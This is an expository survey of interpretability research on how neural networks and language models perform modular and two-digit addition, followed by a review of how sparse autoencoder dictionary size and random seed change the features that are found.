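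- If the phases are independent, $X$ has rank 4 (given at least four neurons), and each row depends on $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a, \cos\theta_b, \sin\theta_b)$. These points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The disc follows from expanding the cosines. With a shared phase $\phi$, a neuron computes

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neurons in the group therefore all receive the same two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum $E_a + E_b$, and differ only in how they weight them. The Clock's circle cannot arise at this point under the theorem's assumptions.

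To see which case holds in practice, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They used the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Pizza and a Clock. In one frequency group from each, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. In a third architecture, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

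The 99% figure is consistent with small phase mismatches. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle $\delta$, a fraction $\sin^2(\delta/2)$ of its variance lies outside the disc's plane, so a mismatch of 10 degrees puts less than 1% outside it. Under the theorem, a group of neurons with such mismatches is strictly a torus, though a very flat one.

Two networks are also a small sample, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. When the phases match, that pair has $a = b$. The pairs for both kinds of transformer clustered near the $a = b$ diagonal, while those for the side-by-side architecture spread widely. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.034 apart, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side architecture. The small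 difference between the two kinds of transformer was still statistically significant.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description of how the frequency groups work together, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

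The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate lists. A group of frequency $f$ gives high scores to the right answer and to numbers a few steps of size $d$ away, where $fd$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. For frequency 17 the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The three main frequencies in the published Pizza network then give these nearest neighbours when the answer is 11:

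| Frequency | Step | Right answer and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 4, 11, 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 50, 11, 31 |
| 44 | 4 (backwards) | 7, 11, 15 |

Only 11 is on all three lists. The real groups produce smoothly declining scores instead of lists, and adding the scores makes 11 stand out. Assuming randomly chosen frequencies and using some approximations, McCracken and colleagues calculated that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a clear lead. They found that the number grew roughly logarithmically in networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Networks with neither used about $n/2$, which is all the frequencies available.

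This account depends on the definition of "algorithm". Nanda's and Zhong's groups used the word for what happens within one frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Under their definition, a Clock and a Pizza could be quite different circuits and still carry out the same algorithm. The geometry paper makes the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are equivalent.

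### Whether a shared disc means a shared algorithm

A disc in the first layer shows what the neurons receive, but not what the network does with it. For example, the neurons of the published Clock network form the same disc as the Pizza's, yet Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on $a - b$. If it read its answers only from the disc, as a Pizza does, its scores would shrink as the two numbers moved apart on the circle, and it should fail on nearly opposite pairs. Something outside the disc probably contributes to its answers.

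Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a candidate in an appendix. A few first-layer neurons also carry a wave in $a + b$, but only in transformers with ordinary attention. This wave is the product term the Clock needs, and the researchers describe attention as a weak non-linearity that supplies a little of it. A principal component analysis would give such a term little weight, because it ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the output. Attention can also affect the output without passing through the MLP, since both write to the residual stream.

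An intervention by McCracken and colleagues suggests that the term is often unnecessary for a correct answer. They replaced first-layer neurons with their fitted simple forms, and the networks still answered every question correctly in a large share of training settings. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Measuring distance irrelevance again after the replacement would be more informative, because it would show whether a Clock network's scores start to behave like a Pizza network's.

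For networks without attention, there is a fuller account of the later steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that add the embeddings, and analysed them with squaring in place of the usual non-linearity. Squaring a neuron with matched phases gives

$$2\cos^2\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\,\big(1 + \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b + 2\phi)\big)$$

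The wave in $a + b$ appears here without any attention. Each neuron's contribution to the scores also contains unwanted terms that depend on its own phase. These terms cancel across a frequency group whose phases are evenly spread, so a researcher would see mostly noise in one neuron but a clear signal in the group. The factor in $a - b$ does not cancel, and even with every frequency present, it leaves false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the true one. For 40 + 30 modulo 59, these would be at 21 and 1. This fits the Pizza well, but it doesn't show that a transformer with ordinary attention computes the sum the same way.

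The two kinds of transformer also still differ, on average, on the original measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both for the architectures they trained. The transformers' values overlapped substantially, and neither measure always distinguished the two kinds, but the averages differed by 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, on the same kind of scale as before. The paper's text describes the transformers as very close to each other, while its own table labels the gap in gradient symmetricity "very strong". The paper also concludes from these measures that both transformers are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that both form the vector-addition disc.

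The paper's broadest claim is that all the architectures, including the side-by-side one, factor the same map from a torus to a circle. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the map is modular addition itself. Two numbers on circles together form a torus, and the answers form a circle, so any network that embeds its inputs this way and solves the task must approximate that map, much as patching a whole layer must transfer the answer. The finding that both transformers pass through a disc is more informative, because the side-by-side architecture solves the task without one.

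Zhong's claim of two separate circuits therefore looks too strong, since both transformers begin with nearly the same vector sum. The "same algorithm" claim is well supported for how frequencies combine, but less so for the computation within each frequency. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, an abstract by the same group, describes both architectures as a mixture, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the output. That seems a better summary than either label alone. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as a Clock.

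Modular multiplication is a clearer case of an apparent difference that disappeared. Earlier researchers had found that networks use nearly all frequencies for multiplication but only a few for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order in which those researchers listed the numbers. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The same wave can have few frequencies when the numbers are listed by exponent and many when they are listed by size.

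Results on these small networks may not carry over to language models, even for similar problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that when Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days or months, it first computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to the right cycle of 24, 7 or 12, whereas the small transformers add and wrap around in one step.

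## Two-digit addition in language models: neurons, digits and a helix

Language models can usually add two-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Since 2024, several groups have tried to explain how, often in the same few models, and their explanations look different. One group found a collection of simple rules, another a single trigonometric algorithm, and a third a separate circuit for each digit. Each group also chose a different unit of analysis, so they may be describing the same computation at different levels of detail. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is a convenient test case for all of these explanations.

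### Neurons as rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. These models treat any number up to several hundred as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer at once. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations.

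The researchers then patched individual neurons in these MLPs. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. When they plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, many plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Other neurons responded to even numbers, or to results with a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and an automated matching procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

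On this account, many neurons each make 95 slightly more likely. For example, one neuron might raise the scores of sums from 90 to 100, another those of odd sums, and another those of multiples of 5. Only 95 is in all three groups, so it gets the highest score, although no single neuron has computed the sum.

Ablation supports this picture. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the given problem brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage tested. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following a robust algorithm.

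They also tried to explain the models' mistakes. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. So even in this account, the number of matching neurons is a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed, and their combined output is a somewhat better one.

### Numbers on a helix

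Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the activation vector for a whole number. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They proposed that the residual stream at the position of a number $a$ has the form

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

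with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the model, turns these nine values into an activation vector. With a single period, the numbers would climb steadily while going round a circle, which gives an ordinary helix. Here there are four circles and one shared line.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle, as in the Clock algorithm from small networks:

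| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. As in the small networks, the other circles help separate neighbouring answers. For example, 95 and 96 are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but 180 degrees apart on the period-2 circle.

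In the main test, a patching experiment, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a different problem, such as 12 + 59, replaced the activation at "12" with the helix's approximation of the activation for 36, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. They compared the helix with the full activation, its first nine principal components and a polynomial in $a$. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each, averaged over 100 pairs of problems in GPT-J.

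| Task | Full activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect and the principal components 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit every ordering. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

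In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication that the Clock would use to combine the angles. The Pizza networks of the previous section also end up with waves in $a + b$ without using the Clock's method, so the evidence for a helix of the sum is much stronger than the evidence for the Clock.

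### Digits and rough estimates

People who add on paper work digit by digit, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for a similar separation by digit in language models. They selected neurons whose activations distinguished the sub-problems at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three digit circuits, whereas Nikankin's group needed 1.5%.

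They then replaced one circuit's activations with those from another problem. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping the units circuit should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. These results use whichever selection threshold worked best, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

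The main experiments used three-digit numbers and avoided carries, so they leave out problems like 36 + 59. For 36 + 59, the units circuit would produce 5 from 6 + 9 and the tens circuit would produce 8 from 3 + 5, giving 85 instead of the correct 95 unless another part of the network supplies the carry.

Using features from a cross-layer transcoder, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, splits addition between paths that don't need an explicit carry. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe the result for this sum: one path estimates the answer at around 92, while another uses only the final digits to compute the last digit, 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the right answer, because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5.

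The features in that account came from a transcoder, so they could be a product of its training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore looked for the same kinds of feature among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the model's output on each of the 10,000 sums, then checked how well this contribution separated, for example, sums ending in 5 from the rest. Their score is the probability that the contribution is higher for a random sum ending in 5 than for a random sum from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance, and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation.

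For every final digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best neuron for 5, in layer 28, scored 0.995 and contributed almost nothing when the sum ended in another digit. These neurons also respond to text outside arithmetic. An automatically generated description of one that responds to sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017, in texts about US presidents. Arora's group also found neurons for the tens digit, but their patterns were noisier. The group suggests that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum, which would fit the rough estimate in Claude.

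### How a neuron can be part of a wave

A neuron that fires only for sums ending in 5 doesn't look much like a wave, but it's easy to build one from waves. Suppose a neuron adds three waves, with periods 10, 5 and 2, each of which peaks when the sum ends in 5:

| Last digit of the sum | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 0.12 |
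| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −2.12 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the neuron is active only when the total is above 1, it responds only to sums ending in 5. The conversion also works in reverse. If ten neurons, one for each final digit, each add a vector to the residual stream that points to their digit's place on a circle, their combined output is a period-10 wave. Each neuron supplies the wave's value at one digit, and in this sense a neuron for sums ending in 5 can be one sample of the wave.

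The two research groups also measured neurons at different points. Nikankin and colleagues plotted activations after the non-linear function, which may already have turned a smooth wave into a sharp rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the preactivations, the values before that function. When they kept only the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, the model still completed 80% of the problems. Replacing those neurons' preactivations with the fitted waves preserved about three quarters of this performance.

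But any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves, because it has only ten values and waves with enough different periods can reproduce any ten values. So the algebra alone can't show that a model uses waves, and one also needs to see what the neurons read and write.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the subspace containing the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, each with activity that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum changes. Each group writes to the plane in which a linear probe finds a circle of the same period.

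One neuron in the period-5 group would fit well in the bag of heuristics. Llama's neurons multiply two values that they read from the residual stream. When the model calculates a time such as six hours after 15:00, this neuron's first value responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and its second responds to offsets that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. A rule for one combination of remainders therefore describes when the neuron is active. Its output is a vector in the period-5 plane, and the vectors from the whole group add up to one that points to the correct remainder, which is the computation the wave describes.

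The multiplication also resembles the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J, which has simpler neurons. In the problems about months, weekdays and hours, each factor responds to just one input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But in ordinary addition, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the resemblance is weaker.

The same 28 neurons handle all these tasks. When the researchers patched the activations that represent the sum in "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. The patch also revealed the correct sum for some questions that the model gets wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". It did so in 63% of these interventions, so many of the model's mistakes about months happen after the addition. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic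 Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar sharing between equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. When a model failed in one format and succeeded in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful format to the failed one repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

The rules for single digits may come later in the network. Arora's clearest neurons for the final digit are all in layers 19 to 31, after the layer that computes the sum as waves. This suggests that Llama first computes the waves, then uses these neurons to convert them into an answer, much as GPT-J's later MLPs read from the helix. But the two studies used different versions of the model, and nobody has traced the connections between the two sets of neurons.

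Arora and colleagues found only one clear neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. This appears to conflict with the layer 18 groups, which include several neurons with periods of 2 and 5. The difference may come from how Arora and colleagues scored neurons. A wave neuron can support one answer when its value is positive and another when it is negative, so its contribution to the output need not single out one remainder.

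### Where the descriptions still come apart

The helix describes well how GPT-J represents numbers for addition, but it leaves out some of what the model represents about them. In the patching table, it does worse than principal components on rounded division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving $x - a = 0$. The last task only requires the model to repeat $a$, so a helix that captured everything GPT-J represents about a number should do nearly as well as the full activation, but it recovers only 68% of the effect. On rounded division, the helix does no better than the polynomial.

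The choice of unit also affects whether addition and subtraction seem to share a mechanism. The helix works well for both, which suggests a common representation of the input. But when Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B most sensitive to each digit position in the two operations, only 9% to 20% were the same. Nikankin's group found that about 45% of each operation's important neurons were unique to it. These findings are compatible if different neurons read from the same number representation. In that case, the claim that the model uses the same mechanism for both operations would be true of the representation but largely false of the neurons.

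Similar waves in two models' number vectors can serve different functions. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text. In both models, the vectors for numbers had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. A linear classifier recovered the last digit from the transformer's vectors with a score of 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance with the LSTM's vectors, even though their period-10 wave was stronger.

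A simplified version of the construction in their proof shows how this can happen. It gives each number a single value, the sum of its last digit and the number left when that digit is removed, so the value of 37 is 7 + 3 = 10. As the numbers increase, the value rises by 1 at most steps and drops by 8 whenever the last digit returns to 0, which creates a strong period-10 wave. But 46 and 55 also have the value 10, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. In the LSTM, the last digit also makes a difference on average, but the variation among numbers with the same last digit hides it.

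This is a serious problem for studies that find waves in a model and infer that the model uses them. It's less serious for the helix in GPT-J, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by patching. They also report that the helix for the sum has less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so finding a helix in all three is weak evidence that they add in the same way.

The digit circuits are harder to reconcile with a rough estimate. Baeumel and colleagues also tested swaps in which the source problem involved a carry. In their example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the new units digit, 2, comes from 347 + 415 = 762. If the rest of the network holds separate digits, the answer should become 572. If it holds an estimate close to 578, the answer should become 582, the nearest number ending in 2. Across 200 pairs of problems, answers that changed only the units digit gained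 much more probability than answers that also added a carry.

This favours the separate-digits account, at least for three-digit sums in Llama 3 8B. But the two accounts often predict the same answer. For example, if the base ends in 6 and the new digit is 3, the nearest candidate also keeps the tens digit unchanged. The researchers pooled all 200 pairs, so the average doesn't isolate the cases where the predictions differ. Analysing those cases separately would be a better test and would need no new method.

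## Sparse autoencoder features: how the size of the dictionary changes the list of concepts

The features in the account of Claude's addition came from a learned dictionary, and researchers must choose how many entries a dictionary has before training it. A model's architecture fixes its number of neurons, but an SAE for GPT-2 small can have 768 entries or 98,304. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers check, for example, that it will never lie. That would require one correct list, regardless of the dictionary's size.

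### Why sparsity favours combined features

An SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ by $\hat{x}$, a weighted sum of its dictionary's directions. Its encoder computes the weights, which are the feature activations $f$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. The directions, which usually have length 1, make up the decoder. In full, training minimises

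$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The number $\lambda$ weights the sparsity penalty $S(f)$, which in the standard version is the sum of the activations. Only some designs include the last term, which brings unused entries back into use. TopK SAEs, a popular variant, have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

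This formula has no term for concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the network represents a blue square as their sum, which has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

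| | Six basic features | Nine combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the combined features have a lower penalty. Once the dictionary has room for nine entries, training therefore favours the combinations, although the network has only six concepts. The combined features are also worse at representing new combinations. If green triangles never appeared in the training data, the dictionary would have no entry for them, and it could not build one exactly from the other eight combinations because activations cannot be negative. The six basic features could still represent green triangles exactly.

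### Splitting and absorption

In real models, several narrower features in a larger dictionary often replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask's group cites a 2023 example from Anthropic in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

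Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the SAE can reduce the penalty, as it did with the blue square, by including the "starts with L" component in the "lion" direction. The general feature then stays off for "lion" but still fires on other L words. A researcher who ablated the general feature would find no effect on "lion" and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter.

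Such gaps don't show up in the texts on which a feature fires, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those and checked whether the feature fired on them too. They tested a dictionary of about a million entries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored well on automatic tests of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

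In all seven SAE designs tested, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't identify the cause. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rare or that did not fire on shortened texts. These made up 51% of features in 65,000-entry dictionaries and 79% in million-entry ones, so the comparison covers a smaller share of the features as dictionaries grow, and probably the simpler ones.

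### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that none of them breaks down into others. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries that double in size from 768 to 98,304 entries. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching.

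For each feature in the larger dictionary, the researchers found the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the best match was below 0.7, they called the feature novel. Adding a novel feature to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error. Adding one of the other features, which they called reconstruction features, usually increased the error because the same information was then included twice. They therefore used these features to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. They could turn the dictionary of 768 entries into one of 12,288 step by step by adding the novel features and swapping in the rest.

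Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary also had a much higher error than the larger one on texts containing this phrase, so it was missing information about "make sure" rather than just describing it more coarsely.

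Each smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Stitching can't show whether the largest was complete, but the last doubling in size still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

The threshold of 0.7 is a rule of thumb, and the researchers used 0.4 for two Gemma dictionaries. In the toy example, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely counts as a reconstruction feature. A feature that combined three known concepts equally would have a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even though it contained nothing new. Most of the novel features are probably not such combinations, since adding them reduced the error.

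### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction features resembled several entries of the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see whether such features were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their larger dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each direction.

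The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts were similar to entries in an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE. Many features in a large dictionary are therefore roughly combinations of features in a small one, which is good evidence that these features are not atomic.

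These parts may not be atomic, because the meta-SAE has a dictionary size too, and a larger one might well divide the Einstein feature differently. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on, and some parts are odd, such as Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, because it decomposes the dictionary's directions without intervening on the model.

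### Ten features or one curve

Unlike colours and shapes, which come in separate kinds, a continuous quantity has no natural number of parts. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE can use only one feature to reconstruct each point. With four evenly spaced feature directions, the SAE misses half the squared length of the points farthest from any direction. That share falls to 15% with eight directions and 4% with sixteen. Because each doubling reduces the error, a larger dictionary might keep adding features for a single quantity.

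Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

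In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that track the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and for most counts two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. The ten features reproduce the curve well, with slight kinks. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count within those six dimensions, it changed whether the model predicted a line break.

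The features were more useful for discovering the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probing and patching without them, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), which could easily have led them to think the model stores the count along a straight line. The features also showed that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately. The researchers had no geometric description of how the model predicts the next word and relied on features alone to explain it.

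The curve better explains how the model compares the current character count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Describing this with features would require a long list of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call these extra pieces a "complexity tax". The geometry also explains why the model needs several such heads. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but heads with different offsets can together distinguish them.

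Dictionary size mattered less here than the circle example suggests. Count features had very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes. The researchers suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the features. A circle has no such starting point. Some splitting still occurred, with three features covering roughly the same counts but responding differently to the line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which studies openly available models, reports similar features that each peak at a certain position in the line, and notes that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

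### The same size with a different random seed

Four evenly spaced directions cover a circle equally well wherever the first one points. An SAE's random starting values, set by a number called the seed, could therefore determine which directions it learns, even if the dictionary size stays the same.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less. Many of the unshared features still had convincing explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its explanation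 scored 0.865 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

The type of SAE strongly affects how many features reappear across training runs. Leask's dictionaries, which used the standard sum penalty, shared 94% of their features at equal size, judged by decoder direction alone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE designs on GPT-2 at similar sparsity. A feature was classed as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other training runs. By that measure, 0.3% of features were unstable with the sum penalty and 9.8% with TopK, though TopK explained more of the variance (89% compared with 83%).

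*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of active features per token in TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model. With 64 active, about 64% of features reappeared in both other runs. With 256 active, only about 3% did, although most features in that dictionary almost never fired.

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs and found that unstable features fired less often than stable ones, and mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing the unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But they are not simply noise, because the unstable features of one run together spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. The researchers reproduced this in artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered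 the other 80 reliably, but found different directions within the plane from run to run.

This suggests that the claim "the model uses this direction" can be false even when a claim about the surrounding subspace is true. However, the subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Lim and colleagues also found that features with many close neighbours were more stable, which complicates the explanation. They had expected these features to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions. The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just neighbouring directions that happened to pass the threshold.

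### Nearly random dictionaries

An SAE with the correct dictionary size can still miss the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

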